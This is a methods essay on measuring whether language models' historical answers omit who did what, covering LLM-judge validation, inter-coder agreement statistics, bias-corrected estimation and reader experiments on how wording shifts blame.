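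The finding that missing agents were mostly "unwarranted" largely repeats the judges' instructions, which included a "hard rule" that no viewpoint ever justifies changing who did what to whom or what caused what. A narrator who was attacked from behind might reasonably not know who the attacker was, but under the rule the missing name would still count as a distortion. People find these cases hard too, since three authors who relabelled 50 disputed cases often disagreed about what was warranted.

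However, the true gap in missing agents may be slightly larger than the reported one, because the judges could excuse distortions only in stories.

None of these objections shows that counting passives is an adequate way to measure missing agents. Shorter texts, assigned narrators and strict instructions might explain why the judges found more missing agents in stories, but even the findings on which both judges agreed were far more common there, while agentless passives were rarer. Readers can also see the problem in the assault passage, which leaves out the attacker without using a passive. But these were stories with assigned narrators. In ordinary answers about history, agentless passives might track missing agents better, and the sixfold difference may not hold.

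### What to count with a parser, and what to compare with a reference account

A grammar count is enough to answer a question about grammar, such as whether one model uses more agentless passives than another. Measuring omission requires a reference account of the event, because parsing a text can't establish what happened.

| Question | Suitable method |
| --- | --- |
| How long is the answer, and how many passives does it contain? | Parser |
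| How often does it use words such as "because" or "police said"? | Word list, with a check on a sample |
| Who or what fills the agent's role in a sentence? | Role labelling |
| Does the judge's quotation appear in the answer? | Exact text search |
| Does the answer mention the act, and can readers recover its agent? | Model judge with the reference account |
| Does it state a settled causal link? | Model judge with the reference account |
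| Does it hedge something settled, or state something disputed as fact? | Model judge with the reference account |

Parsers and role labellers can also flag sentences such as "Violence engulfed the village", where an event fills the agent's role, for the judge or a human coder to check. These tools shouldn't reject an answer by themselves, and the judge should still read the answers they don't flag, because a search for passives would have missed the assault story.

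Before using a judge on real answers, researchers can test it on constructed answers whose codes they already know, such as the two about Bloody Sunday. They can then check that the judge keeps the same code for the agent when they add "brutally" or "unprovoked" to a sentence that already identifies the agent, and that it changes the code for a claim's source when they move the claim into a quotation.

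Parser counts are worth publishing even though they can't replace the judge. The same version of a parser gives the same count every time, while a judge's strictness may change when its developer updates the model. Reporting both measures can also show when only an assistant's style has changed. For example, a new version might use half as many passives as the old one but have the same agent omission rate, so readers are no more likely to learn who acted.

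## Checking the coding against human judgment

A model judge can code 25,000 items cheaply, but only people who read the same answers can establish whether its codes are right. Human coders also make mistakes and sometimes disagree for good reasons, so researchers need to know how well they agree with each other before using their codes to grade the judge.

### Preparing and coding the sample

The work begins with a codebook, which defines each code and gives examples and counterexamples. For "agent missing", the vague "Armed men burned the village" could serve as an example and "Soldiers burned the village" as a counterexample. Menzner and Leidner (2026) say in *Multi-Label Agreement* that a codebook typically takes several rounds of trial coding, with changes after each. Coders need training as well as a codebook, as the Causal News Corpus's untrained online workers showed. Researchers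 should measure the final agreement on new answers, because coders tend to agree on answers they have just argued about.

Coders shouldn't know which model wrote an answer or what the judge decided about it. Researchers can remove model names and stock phrases such as "As an AI", but coders may still recognize a model's style. To check whether the blinding worked, researchers can ask coders afterwards to guess which model wrote each answer.

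The coders need two samples. A random sample shows how common each code is and includes acts where the judge missed something. But if 2% of acts lack an agent, a random sample of 200 will contain only about four of them, too few to show whether coders can recognise a missing agent. The second sample therefore comes from the acts the judge flagged. It can't replace the random sample, because it would reveal the judge's false alarms but none of its misses. Researchers should also record each act's chance of being sampled, which they will need to correct the judge's totals.

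At least two people then code every sampled act, working alone, and the researchers measure agreement separately for each code because an overall figure can mislead. In an example from Menzner and Leidner, three people labelled a news sentence using a list of 31 types of bias. The first chose political bias and projection. The second and third both chose unsubstantiated claims and word choice, and the second added speculation. The first person shared no labels with the others, yet overall agreement was 89% because none of them had chosen any of the other 26 types. Overall agreement would be inflated in the same way for any coding scheme with many rarely used codes.

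Next, the researchers decide which disagreements to resolve and which to keep. They compare the judge with the coders only after that, separately for each code and each party to the conflict. The fairest comparison is between the judge's agreement with each coder and that coder's agreement with the others.

### High agreement, low kappa

Suppose two coders check 100 acts for a missing agent. Each flags five acts, but only one act is on both lists.

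| | Second coder: missing | Second coder: not missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First coder: missing | 1 | 4 |
| First coder: not missing | 4 | 91 |

The coders agree on 92 of the 100 acts, which sounds excellent. But they would agree on most acts even if they flagged five each at random. Chance-corrected coefficients try to allow for this, and most have the same form:

coefficient = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

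Cohen's kappa and Fleiss' kappa differ in how they calculate the agreement expected by chance. Cohen's kappa uses how often each coder applied each code. If two coders each flag 5% of acts, by chance they would both flag 0.05 × 0.05 of the acts and both pass 0.95 × 0.95 of them, so the expected agreement is 90.5%. If they actually agree on 92% of acts, kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or 0.16. Fleiss' kappa pools the coders' figures and works with more than two coders.

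Krippendorff's alpha instead compares the observed rate of disagreement with the rate expected by chance. The coders disagreed on 8% of acts, and two codes drawn at random from all 200 would differ 9.55% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.08 / 0.0955, also 0.16. Alpha is useful for larger projects because it works with any number of coders and with acts that some of them didn't code.

For a yes-or-no code, Gwet's AC1 sets the expected agreement at 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5%, which gives an AC1 of (0.92 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095), or 0.91. The same coders' agreement looks barely better than chance by kappa but nearly perfect by AC1. The next table shows that the coefficients agree when the code is common.

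| | Rare code | Common code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acts that both coders flagged | 1 | 46 |
| Acts that only one coder flagged | 8 | 8 |
| Acts that neither coder flagged | 91 | 46 |
| Raw agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

Some statisticians regard the low kappa as a defect. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, had three evaluators classify 57 clinical trials by whether they randomised individuals or whole communities. All three agreed on 84% of the trials, but kappa was only 0.04, while AC1 was 0.88. Zec and colleagues conclude that AC1 might always be the better choice. But their data also give anyone looking for community trials a reason to worry about the low kappa. One evaluator found four such trials, another found six and the third found none, so there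 was no trial that all three identified as a community trial.

*Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023) quotes a similar reply from Kraemer and colleagues, who say that high reliability is very difficult to achieve when the subjects are nearly all alike. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* reports that when coders agree only that something is absent, kappa can be negative while AC1 stays close to the raw agreement. Menzner and Leidner add that AC1 can be positive even if the coders choose independently. In the example above, coders who flagged 5% of acts at random would get an AC1 of about 0.90 on average, so the real coders' 0.91 is little better than chance.

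Kappa and alpha are therefore safer for missing agents, which can be rare, but they are unstable when there are few positive cases. If the two coders had agreed on two of the five acts each flagged, instead of one, kappa would have risen from 0.16 to 0.37. The extra sample of flagged acts adds positive cases, but its coefficients need separate reporting because missing agents are more common in it. Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the main coefficient in advance and also reporting raw agreement, how common each code is, and at least one alternative coefficient. Printing the counts also helps, because "both coders flagged one of the nine acts that either flagged" is easier to understand than any coefficient.

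### HistoricalMisinfo: five raters and 30 responses

For HistoricalMisinfo, Ortu and colleagues had five volunteers rate 30 responses. The volunteers were graduate students in natural language processing with different cultural backgrounds, and none took part as a historian. Like the model judges, they first gave a yes-or-no verdict and then graded the failures on the four-point scale that includes sanitisation. AC1 among the five was 0.56. The three model judges' majority verdict matched the volunteers' majority verdict 86.2% of the time, with an AC1 of 0.72.

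Ortu and colleagues don't say which stage these figures cover, but the comparison with the judges must concern the first, yes-or-no stage. Raw agreement of 86.2% and an AC1 of 0.72 imply an expected agreement of 50%. AC1's expected agreement can reach 50% with two categories but can't exceed 25% with four.

An expected agreement of 50% also means that about half of the sampled verdicts were failures, while the judges failed only about 22% of responses on average across the full set of neutral requests. A balanced sample is a sensible way to test a judge, and it means that AC1 isn't inflated, since kappa would be about the same. But the 86.2% can't be used to estimate the judges' accuracy on the full dataset.

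The sample is also very small. No whole number of responses out of 30 gives 86.2%, but 25 out of 29 does, so one response may be missing. With 25 matches out of 29, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from about 69% to 95%. On the AC1 scale, that is roughly 0.39 to 0.89, a range that includes the volunteers' 0.56. Ortu and colleagues say the confidence intervals for the two figures don't overlap, which is hard to reconcile with this range.

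They also conclude that the judges are at least as consistent as human annotators, but the comparison favours the judges. The 0.72 is the agreement between two majorities, and a majority vote cancels out some individual errors. The 0.56 is the agreement between individual volunteers. Comparing each judge with each volunteer would be fairer.

The judges agreed with each other much less when they graded failures on a finer scale than when they gave yes-or-no answers. They agreed on 77.7% of the yes-or-no answers, with an AC1 of 0.66, although the same figures imply a kappa of only about 0.36. They gave failures the same grade 59.2% of the time. AC2, a version of AC1 that gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.35 or 0.31 depending on how much credit it gave. The volunteers also graded failures, but Ortu and colleagues don't report how closely the volunteers' grades matched each other or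 the judges' grades.

The human check therefore gives some support to the overall failure rates, but not to the finding that many failures were sanitised. That finding is closer to agent deletion, so a study of omissions would need to check it first.

### ReTold-2k: three authors and 50 disputed cases

Park and colleagues chose hard cases to check, 50 judgments on which the two model judges had split. Three of the authors relabelled them, seeing the passages that a judge had flagged but not the judges' verdicts or each other's labels. They labelled each case "warranted", "not warranted" or "no distortion". The last column below is calculated from the reported counts.

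| What the judges had split over | Cases | All three authors agreed | All three differed | Fleiss' kappa | Agreement between pairs of authors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether a distortion occurred | 32 | 13 | 2 | 0.38 | 58% |
| Whether it was warranted | 18 | 2 | 6 | −0.07 | 30% |

A negative kappa means the authors agreed less often than chance would predict. In the 18 cases about warrant, chance would have produced about 34% agreement. The individual labels show that the disagreement wasn't random error.

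| | Warranted | Not warranted | No distortion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First author | 15 | 0 | 3 |
| Second author | 2 | 12 | 4 |
| Third author | 5 | 5 | 8 |

The first author accepted nearly every change as the narrator's right, while the second rejected most of them. The two share a first language, so Park and colleagues rule out language as the explanation for their disagreement.

Park and colleagues conclude that people converge on whether a distortion occurred but disagree about whether it was warranted. These 18 cases support the claim about disagreement well, but "converge" is too strong. The authors were unanimous in only 13 of the 32 cases in the first group. In the second group, where both judges had found a distortion, the third author found none in eight of the 18 cases. The authors also chose from all three labels in both groups, so the 0.38 doesn't measure only whether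 they agreed that a distortion occurred.

These figures also don't show how reliable the judges are in general, as Park and colleagues acknowledge. They took every case from judgments on which the judges disagreed, so low agreement among people is unsurprising. They report no human check of the cases on which both judges agreed, so a mistake that both judges made would have gone unnoticed. The authors had also designed the scheme, and other people might have understood it differently.

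A reference account should make some of these disagreements less common because it includes a rule about which omissions a short answer justifies. The authors struggled partly because they had to decide what a fictional narrator may leave out, a problem that doesn't arise when someone asks what happened.

### Who should judge

Different coding questions need different judges, and neither graduate students nor a study's own authors are an obvious choice. Linguists, or others trained in grammar, are well placed to decide whether a sentence states an agent or how much of the sentence a hedge covers. Historians should decide which claims about an event are settled.

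Historians may be a poor choice for judging whether readers can recover the agent from an answer. Someone who has studied Bloody Sunday knows which regiment fired and may fill in the name without noticing that it is missing from the text. People who know little about the event are better judges because they have only the text to rely on.

Members of the affected groups may recognise a word as one side's name for an event, or notice that an act is missing from the reference account. They can contribute most while the researchers are still drawing up the account, because coders can't score a model for omitting an act that the account doesn't include. The researchers need people from more than one side, and several from each group, since people who lived through the same event may remember and interpret it differently.

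Recruiting coders from across the political range tests whether the codes depend on the coder's sympathies. For Bloody Sunday, Irish nationalists and unionists could code the same answers. A unionist who disputes the second inquiry's findings can still agree that an answer omits who shot the thirteen civilians, because the coder only has to compare the answer with the account. If both groups find that the same model omits more agents, the result is harder to dismiss as political.

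The researchers should compare agreement within each group with agreement between the groups. A single kappa for all coders can be low because the coders were careless or because two groups each read the text consistently but differently. More training may reduce carelessness, but it shouldn't be used to persuade one group to change its reading.

### One agreed label or several

Settling on one label per act makes sense because some disagreements are plain mistakes, such as missing a "by" phrase, that a short discussion will fix. A single label also makes it possible to calculate one omission rate and count the judge's errors.

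The argument against it is that the label may depend on who took part. In ReTold-2k's check, if only "not warranted" counts as a fault, the first author would report no faults in the 18 cases (0%), the second would report 12 (67%) and the third would report five (28%). A majority vote doesn't solve this, because six of the 18 cases have no majority. Park and colleagues therefore publish each judge's and each author's labels separately and suggest comparing any new system with each judge in turn.

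The two approaches suit different codes. Coders can usually settle whether an answer mentions an act or contains the words "the army" by pointing to the text, so one label is enough. If they discuss whether a reader could recover an agent and still disagree, the researchers can keep both labels and calculate the omission rate under each. A model comparison is more convincing if it holds under every coder's labels than if it depends on how disagreements were settled. Either way, the original labels should stay in the published data so others can see how much the discussion changed.

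### Correcting the judge with a small human sample

Even a fairly accurate judge can produce misleading totals. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, simulated a statistical analysis based on automated labels that were 90% accurate. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time. Coding more texts with the same judge doesn't help, because the judge repeats its errors.

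Suppose human coders check 200 randomly chosen acts from one model's answers and find the agent missing in 38 of them, or 19%. The judge flags 26 of the same acts, or 13%. It catches 24 of the 38 missing agents and raises two false alarms. The judge also codes 4,000 other acts that no person has read and flags 12% of them.

Prediction-powered inference combines these figures. In the simple form given by *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), it takes the judge's rate on the unread acts and adds the average error that the human sample reveals:

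corrected rate = judge's rate on unread acts + (human rate − judge's rate on the human sample)

The corrected rate here is 12% + (19% − 13%), or 18%. This is slightly below the coders' 19% because the judge's results suggest that the coders' sample contained more missing agents than usual.

| Estimate | Agents missing | 95% margin of error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge alone | 12% | ±1.0 points |
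| Human sample alone | 19% | ±5.4 points |
| Corrected | 18% | ±4.0 points |

The judge's own figure looks the most precise but is probably about six points too low. Without the judge, people would have to code roughly 375 acts instead of 200 to match the corrected estimate's margin.

A poor judge makes the correction less useful but doesn't bias it. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a tuned version that gives the judge less weight when its codes are uninformative, so the result can be at least as precise as an estimate from the human sample alone. But in an experiment in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), language models' preferences correlated only weakly with people's, and the tuned method improved the estimate only marginally.

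*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that the predictions must be independent of the data used for the final estimate. So researchers who improve the judge's instructions by studying its mistakes need a new human-coded sample for the correction, because the judge will look more accurate on the old sample than it is on other texts.

The simple formula assumes a random sample, but coders may also have read extra acts that the judge flagged. Egami and colleagues' method, design-based supervised learning, allows for this as long as every act had a known chance of selection greater than zero. It starts with a prediction for every act, which in the simplest case is just the judge's code. For acts that a person has coded, it then adds a correction:

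corrected value = prediction + (human code − prediction) / chance of selection

Suppose the judge flags 80 of another model's 4,000 acts as missing an agent. Coders read half of the flagged acts (40) and one in twenty of the rest (196). They reject ten of the judge's flags and find two missing agents that it overlooked. Given the sampling rates, each rejected flag stands for two and each overlooked agent for twenty, so the estimated number of missing agents is 80 − 20 + 40 = 100, or 2.5% of the acts. Pooling the coded acts without these weights would give 32 out of 236, or 14%. The corrected figure is still imprecise, because finding one more overlooked agent would raise it by half a percentage point.

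Both methods treat the human codes as correct. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) extends the second method to cases where coders make mistakes. Two people code the whole sample, and an expert reviews some of the acts, favoring those on which the coders disagreed. In the paper's experiments, when the coders' labels were informative, this reduced the typical error by 10–17% compared with using the expert's labels alone. For subjective codes, Chew and Williams define the true label as whatever the chosen review procedure would assign, so the correction can't remove a bias that the expert shares with the judge.

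Comparing two models needs more care. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use an older formula based on how often the judge detects a real case and how often it raises a false alarm:

corrected rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

In the first example, the judge detects 24 of 38 missing agents (63%) and wrongly flags two of the other 162 acts (1.2%), so the formula corrects its 12% to about 17%. Error rates measured once may not hold for every model, because a judge may code one model's answers more accurately than another's.

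*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example in which a judge's errors reversed the ranking of two models. On a set of biology questions, Google's Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, but one judge's uncorrected verdicts made Gemma look 12.7 points worse than Qwen. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates made Gemma look 33 points worse, because the judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Prediction-powered inference with a separate human-labeled sample for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points. No correction can fully make up for a judge this poor, so Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's error rates for each model and making weaker claims when those rates are high.

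The number of acts people need to code depends on the judge and the precision required. In one example from Lee and colleagues, a judge with a 90% detection rate and a 30% false alarm rate needs about 200 human labels to give a confidence interval less than ten points wide. *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?* (2023) reports that design-based supervised learning with only 25 expert labels produced intervals that contained the true value more than 86% of the time on every task tested, although researchers usually aim for 95%. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides software for calculating the number in advance. A study of five models should plan for five such samples, and for more if it also compares how each model treats the two sides of a conflict.

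## Testing whether the measured wording changes whom readers blame

Human coders and a model judge can agree on every act and still be counting a wording that doesn't affect whom readers blame. For example, coders would agree almost perfectly on how often an answer contains "did not" instead of "didn't", but that choice wouldn't make readers blame an army less. To find out which wordings matter, and how often readers fill in a missing agent for themselves, researchers have to give people different versions of the same account and ask whom they blame.

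Only an experiment that assigns the wording at random can show whether wording changes blame, because blame can also affect which words people choose. Fausey and Boroditsky (2010), in *How much for a transitive?*, searched the records of trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, from 1674 to 1913. When the charge was killing, 65% of cases ended in a guilty verdict if the record contained "killed", and 56% if it contained "died". But people may have said "killed" more often when the defendant looked guilty. Buyruk and Boroditsky (2023), in *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?*, found a similar link when they showed people an event and asked them to describe it. Those who thought the outcome was intentional were more likely to use transitive verbs, as in "he broke it".

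### Accidents with and without an agent

In their first experiment, Fausey and Boroditsky gave 236 Stanford students one of two accounts of a restaurant fire. Both described a Mrs. Smith getting up from dinner, using the same nouns, verbs and adjectives. In the agentive account, "she toppled the candle and ignited the whole tablecloth". In the non-agentive one, "the candle toppled and the whole tablecloth ignited". The students rated her blame from 1 to 7 and decided how much of the $1,500 damage she should pay.

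In a second experiment, 179 students also read that an independent panel had given her a blame score of 1, 4 or 7 on a scale from 0 to 8. A third experiment used a famous event, the 2004 Super Bowl show in which Justin Timberlake exposed Janet Jackson's breast. Its 589 participants, recruited online, read either that he "tore part of the bodice" or that "part of the bodice tore". Some of them also watched the video.

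| Judgment | Agentive account | Non-agentive account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mrs. Smith's blame, from 1 to 7 | 4.83 | 4.01 |
| Her payment | $935 | $689 |
| Her payment when readers knew the panel's score | $731 | $578 |
| Timberlake's share of the blame | 38.8% | 30.5% |
| Timberlake's fine | $88,818 | $57,989 |

The effect on Mrs. Smith's blame was d = 0.53. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The wording still affected Timberlake's blame when people watched the video. But the panel's score affected payments more than the wording did. Raising the score from 1 to 7 increased the average payment by about $549, compared with $153 for the agentive account.

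The agent omission rate would probably miss this difference in blame. The non-agentive account reads, "As Mrs. Smith reached to grab the napkin, the candle toppled", so most coders would probably mark the agent as recoverable from the same sentence. Both accounts would then score zero, even though readers blamed Mrs. Smith less after reading the non-agentive one.

Readers may have had a good reason to let the wording affect how much blame they assigned. A candle that topples while someone is reaching across a table might have been unsteady, and a writer who avoids "she toppled it" may be hinting at that. Fausey and Boroditsky acknowledge that two such wordings often don't carry the same information. A massacre leaves much less room for this doubt than an accident does, so wording could have a smaller effect on blame for the events that matter most here.

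### The replication in English and Croatian

In *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame*, Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić (2022) repeated the two restaurant experiments with US residents in English and with students in Croatian. They preregistered the study, recording their plan before collecting the data. *Uloga lingvističke agentivnosti u pripisivanju krivnje nakon slučajnih događaja* (Posavec, 2023), a master's thesis that Tonković supervised, gives the effect sizes for the first experiment.

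| Judgment | Original, English | Replication, English | Replication, Croatian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blame | d = 0.53 | d = 0.58 | d = 0.18 |
| Payment | d = 0.52 | d = 0.47 | No effect found |

The second experiment also succeeded in English and found no effect in Croatian.

Posavec then wrote 13 new stories about accidents and gave them to 462 Croatian speakers. The agentive version increased blame in four stories and punishment in none. Only one of those effects remained significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. In that story, somebody loses control of a drone, and the non-agentive version describes the drone as heading straight for a cyclist. Posavec suggests that the drone takes the agent's role, much as "violence" does in "Violence engulfed the village". One story in 13 is weak support for that idea, but it is a good reason to keep recording what replaces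 the agent.

The difference between the English and Croatian results may come from who took part and how the studies were run, rather than from the languages. The Americans in the replication were paid adults, and the Croatians were unpaid students. Posavec's participants also judged all 13 stories, and some had read in the recruitment posts that they would be assigning blame, so they may have thought harder about their answers. Alternatively, Croatian speakers may often describe accidents without an agent and so infer little from such wording, but nobody has measured how often they do this. Until somebody does, a researcher comparing a model's answers in several languages shouldn't assume that a missing agent has the same effect in each.

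### Police killings on American television

In *Officer-Involved*, Moreno-Medina, Ouss and colleagues (2025) studied both the wording of real news and its effect on readers. They collected captions from US television news from 2013 to 2019 and found about 467,000 sentences describing 5,759 killings by police and 7,943 by civilians. For the civilian killings, they kept only stories that named a suspect, because a reporter who doesn't know who the killer is has to leave him out.

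The software linked the words that referred to the same person, then used semantic role labelling to find who had shot whom. It searched for four constructions, which can overlap. The last column of the table adjusts for differences between victims, dates, places and television stations.

| Construction | Example | Sentences about civilian killings | Increase for police killings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
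| Passive | "was killed by a police officer" | 16.9% | 5.1 points |
| No agent | "was killed" | 15.0% | 1.5 points |
| Intransitive verb | "died" | 10.8% | 1.8 points |
| Nominalization | "officer-involved shooting" | 2.8% | 1.2 points |
| Any of the four | | 29.4% | 7.4 points |

In the first sentences of stories, the overall gap was 12 points, and it was also larger when the victim had no reported weapon. These figures are percentages of sentences, so a sentence without an agent counts even if the next one names the officer. An agent omission rate for the same stories would probably be lower.

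In the experiment, 2,402 US residents read a short story about a real police killing, with the names removed. The versions differed in how the headline and body described the killing. Half the readers also read that the dead man "was reportedly armed". At the end, participants retold the story in their own words, and two assistants coded half of the retellings without knowing which version each person had read.

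| Headline | Retelling said that the officer shot or killed the man | Retelling gave no agent for the killing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "A police officer killed a 52-year-old man" | 92% | 7% |
| "A 52-year-old man was killed by a police officer" | 91% | 9% |
| "A 52-year-old man was killed in an officer-involved shooting" | 90% | 19% |
| "A 52-year-old man died in an officer-involved shooting" | 76% | 29% |

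Readers of the two "officer-involved" versions were 9 percentage points less likely than readers of the active version to hold the officer morally responsible, a relative decrease of 13%. Support for penalties from the police department fell by 7%, and support for legal penalties by 8%. The passive version that named the officer did not significantly change any of these judgments.

Telling readers that the man was reportedly armed lowered judgments of responsibility by 9 points, about as much as removing the agent did. It also reduced support for the two kinds of penalty by 19% and 22%, much more than removing the agent did.

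Sentences with no explicit agent account for only 3.4 points of the 7.4-point gap in the television figures. Most of the rest presumably comes from passives that name the officer after "by", which had no significant effect on readers in the experiment. The smaller figure is therefore a better measure of how far television wording protects the police.

The passive may sometimes affect blame. Among readers who heard nothing about a weapon, the estimates pointed towards less blame after the passive, and *Strategies of Blaming on Social Media* (Hansson, Fuoli and Page, 2023) cites two earlier studies in which readers blamed an agent more after an active sentence than after a passive one. It also describes a 2018 experiment by Hart on reports of protests, in which readers assigned blame differently when protesters "clashed with" police officers than when they "attacked" them. Both wordings name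 the protesters, so a count of missing agents wouldn't detect the difference.

In their retellings, nine in ten readers of "killed in an officer-involved shooting" said that the officer had shot or killed the man, almost as many as among readers of the active version. Moreno-Medina and colleagues conclude that this wording changed how people reacted to the killing, not what they knew about it. The wording "died" seems to have changed what they knew as well. If so, giving an answer full credit when the agent is recoverable accurately records what readers can find out, but is too generous as a prediction of whom they will blame.

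The retellings are weaker evidence for two reasons. People wrote them after answering questions about the officer's responsibility for the death, and some may have learned from those questions who fired. Also, the two columns in the third row add to 109%, so at least 9% of those retellings counted both as saying that the officer did it and as giving no agent.

Moreno-Medina and colleagues also found that people who answered a national survey just after local television had used more of these constructions tended to favour more money for the police. This result is weaker evidence than the experiment because the killings themselves may have differed.

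### Italian reports of femicide

In *Dead or Murdered?*, Minnema, Gemelli and colleagues (2022) took 400 real, unedited sentences from Italian news reports of men killing women and had 240 people, mostly students, rate them from 0 to 5. Each person answered one of three questions: where the sentence directs attention, what it presents as the cause of the death, or whom it accuses. About ten people answered each question for each sentence.

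Minnema and colleagues report scores by grammatical construction only for attention. The table shows some of the scores for attention on the murderer, with English examples.

| Wording | Attention on the murderer |
| --- | --- |
| Active verb of killing ("he killed her") | 3.90 |
| Noun for the killing ("the murder") | 2.01 |
| Passive verb of killing ("she was killed") | 1.95 |
| Verb of dying ("she died") | 1.87 |
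| Noun for a disaster ("the tragedy") | 1.32 |
| Noun for the death ("her death") | 0.97 |

The passive halves the attention on the murderer, leaving him barely more prominent than in "she died." The two studies measured different things, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the American experiment. The Italian category includes passives with and without a "by" phrase, and the real sentences differed in content as well as grammar. Attention also differs from blame, since a reader can notice that a sentence is mainly about the victim and still hold the killer fully responsible. Even the third question asked whom the sentence accuses, which may differ from whom the rater would blame.

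Minnema and colleagues also trained programs to predict the ratings, which would let researchers estimate readers' reactions to thousands of new texts. One of the best, a small Italian language model, explained 61% of the variation in ratings of how strongly a sentence accused the murderer. A much simpler program that only counted words explained 49%, helped by words such as *uccide* ("kills") and *moglie* ("wife"), so vocabulary alone predicts much of the variation.

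The programs did worst on the rating that a study of missing agents would need most, which measured how far a sentence presents the death as spontaneous, with nobody and nothing causing it. No program explained more than about a tenth of the variation in that rating, and the small Italian model did worse than guessing the average every time, so these programs can't yet replace readers.

### GPT-4o's accounts of two protests

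None of these experiments used text from a language model. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 people read summaries of the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led to departments of ethnic studies. The summaries came either from Wikipedia or from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones. GPT-4o wrote default, liberal and conservative versions, all factually accurate. Readers then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored these from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

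| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | d = 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | d = 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | d = −0.13 |

The default summaries moved opinions by a tenth of a point. Shu and colleagues describe this as a shift from a moderate stance towards a somewhat liberal one, which makes it sound larger than it is, because both averages lie about halfway between those stances. When they divided readers into liberals, moderates and conservatives, the default summaries had no significant effect in any group. Still, nobody had told GPT-4o to persuade anyone, and a small effect could add up if many people learn history from such summaries.

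The study varied the overall framing of the summaries, so it can't show whether naming agents or causes affected the result. The GPT-4o and Wikipedia texts could also have differed in emphasis, tone and choice of facts. In addition, the study measured opinions about strikes or school curricula in general. A reader could blame the employers of 1919 more after reading one version without changing their mind about strikes today.

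### Restoring agents and causes in a model's answers

A more direct test would take answers that a model wrote, restore only the missing agents or causal links, and compare readers' reactions to the two versions. In a partial precedent, *Responsibility Perspective Transfer for Italian Femicide News*, Minnema, Lai and colleagues (2023) tried to automatically rewrite descriptions of violence against women to change how much blame readers perceive. For this, they assembled 2,571 pairs of sentences that describe the same case and largely the same events, with one sentence in each pair putting more blame on the perpetrator. The paired sentences can still differ in other ways, so an experiment on missing agents needs more narrowly targeted edits.

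Each answer would have four versions. For the burned village, they might contain these sentences:

| Version | Wording |
| --- | --- |
| As the model wrote it | The village was burned in March. Hundreds of families fled. |
| Agent restored | The village was burned by the army in March. Hundreds of families fled. |
| Link restored | The village was burned in March, so hundreds of families fled. |
| Both restored | The village was burned by the army in March, so hundreds of families fled. |

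The version that names the agent stays in the passive. If the researchers changed it to "The army burned the village", they couldn't tell whether readers responded to the name or to the active verb. They could add the active sentence as a fifth version to measure the verb's effect separately. Changing "twelve villagers died" to "soldiers killed twelve villagers" restores the agent and the cause together, so such an edit belongs only in the version that restores both.

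Editors should add only details that the reference account marks as settled, and no adjectives. If a restored answer is noticeably longer than the original, they should add a similar number of words of neutral detail to the original. Coders who don't know the purpose of the edits can then code all the versions to check that only the intended codes changed.

Readers would answer three kinds of question in a set order. First, they would retell the event and say who carried out each act, with "the text didn't say" as one possible answer. No question should mention the army until they have done this. They would then divide the blame among the parties, with the option to blame chance or nobody. Last, they would rate how fair the account was to each side.

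More blame can be a good or bad result, depending on what is known about the event. If the army's responsibility is settled, restoring its name should bring readers closer to the reference account. If the agent is unknown, an edit that inserts a suspect would also increase blame, but it would be harmful. The experiment should therefore include some events where the agent is unknown. Fairness ratings could move in the opposite direction from recall, because people who sympathise with the army may find an answer less fair once it names the soldiers. Researchers therefore need readers from both sides, and some who know little about the event.

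The number of readers needed depends on the size of the effect that the researchers expect. With the usual 5% threshold for significance, fewer than 60 readers per version are enough for an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one for Mrs. Smith. An effect of d = 0.14 requires about 800 per version. The experiment also needs many events, since Posavec found an effect on blame in only four of 13 stories. Each person should read only a few of them, because readers who see the same questions repeatedly may work out what the study is about.

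### Using readers' reactions to weight the scores

The agent omission rate treats a recoverable agent exactly like a stated one. If the experiment showed that readers react differently, researchers could give recoverable agents a partial penalty. Let *R* be the number of acts whose agent is recoverable but not stated with the act, and let *w* be the drop in blame when the agent is recoverable, divided by the drop when it is missing altogether. With *D* and *M* as before,

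weighted omission rate = (*D* + *w* × *R*) / *M*

Suppose a missing agent lowers blame by 1 point on a seven-point scale and a recoverable one lowers it by 0.4 points, so that *w* is 0.4. These invented figures can be applied to the two constructed answers about Bloody Sunday.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents missing (*D*) | 0 | 4 |
| Agents recoverable but not stated with the act (*R*) | 2 | 2 |
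| Acts mentioned (*M*) | 7 | 6 |
| Unweighted rate | 0% | 67% |
| Weighted rate | 11% | 80% |

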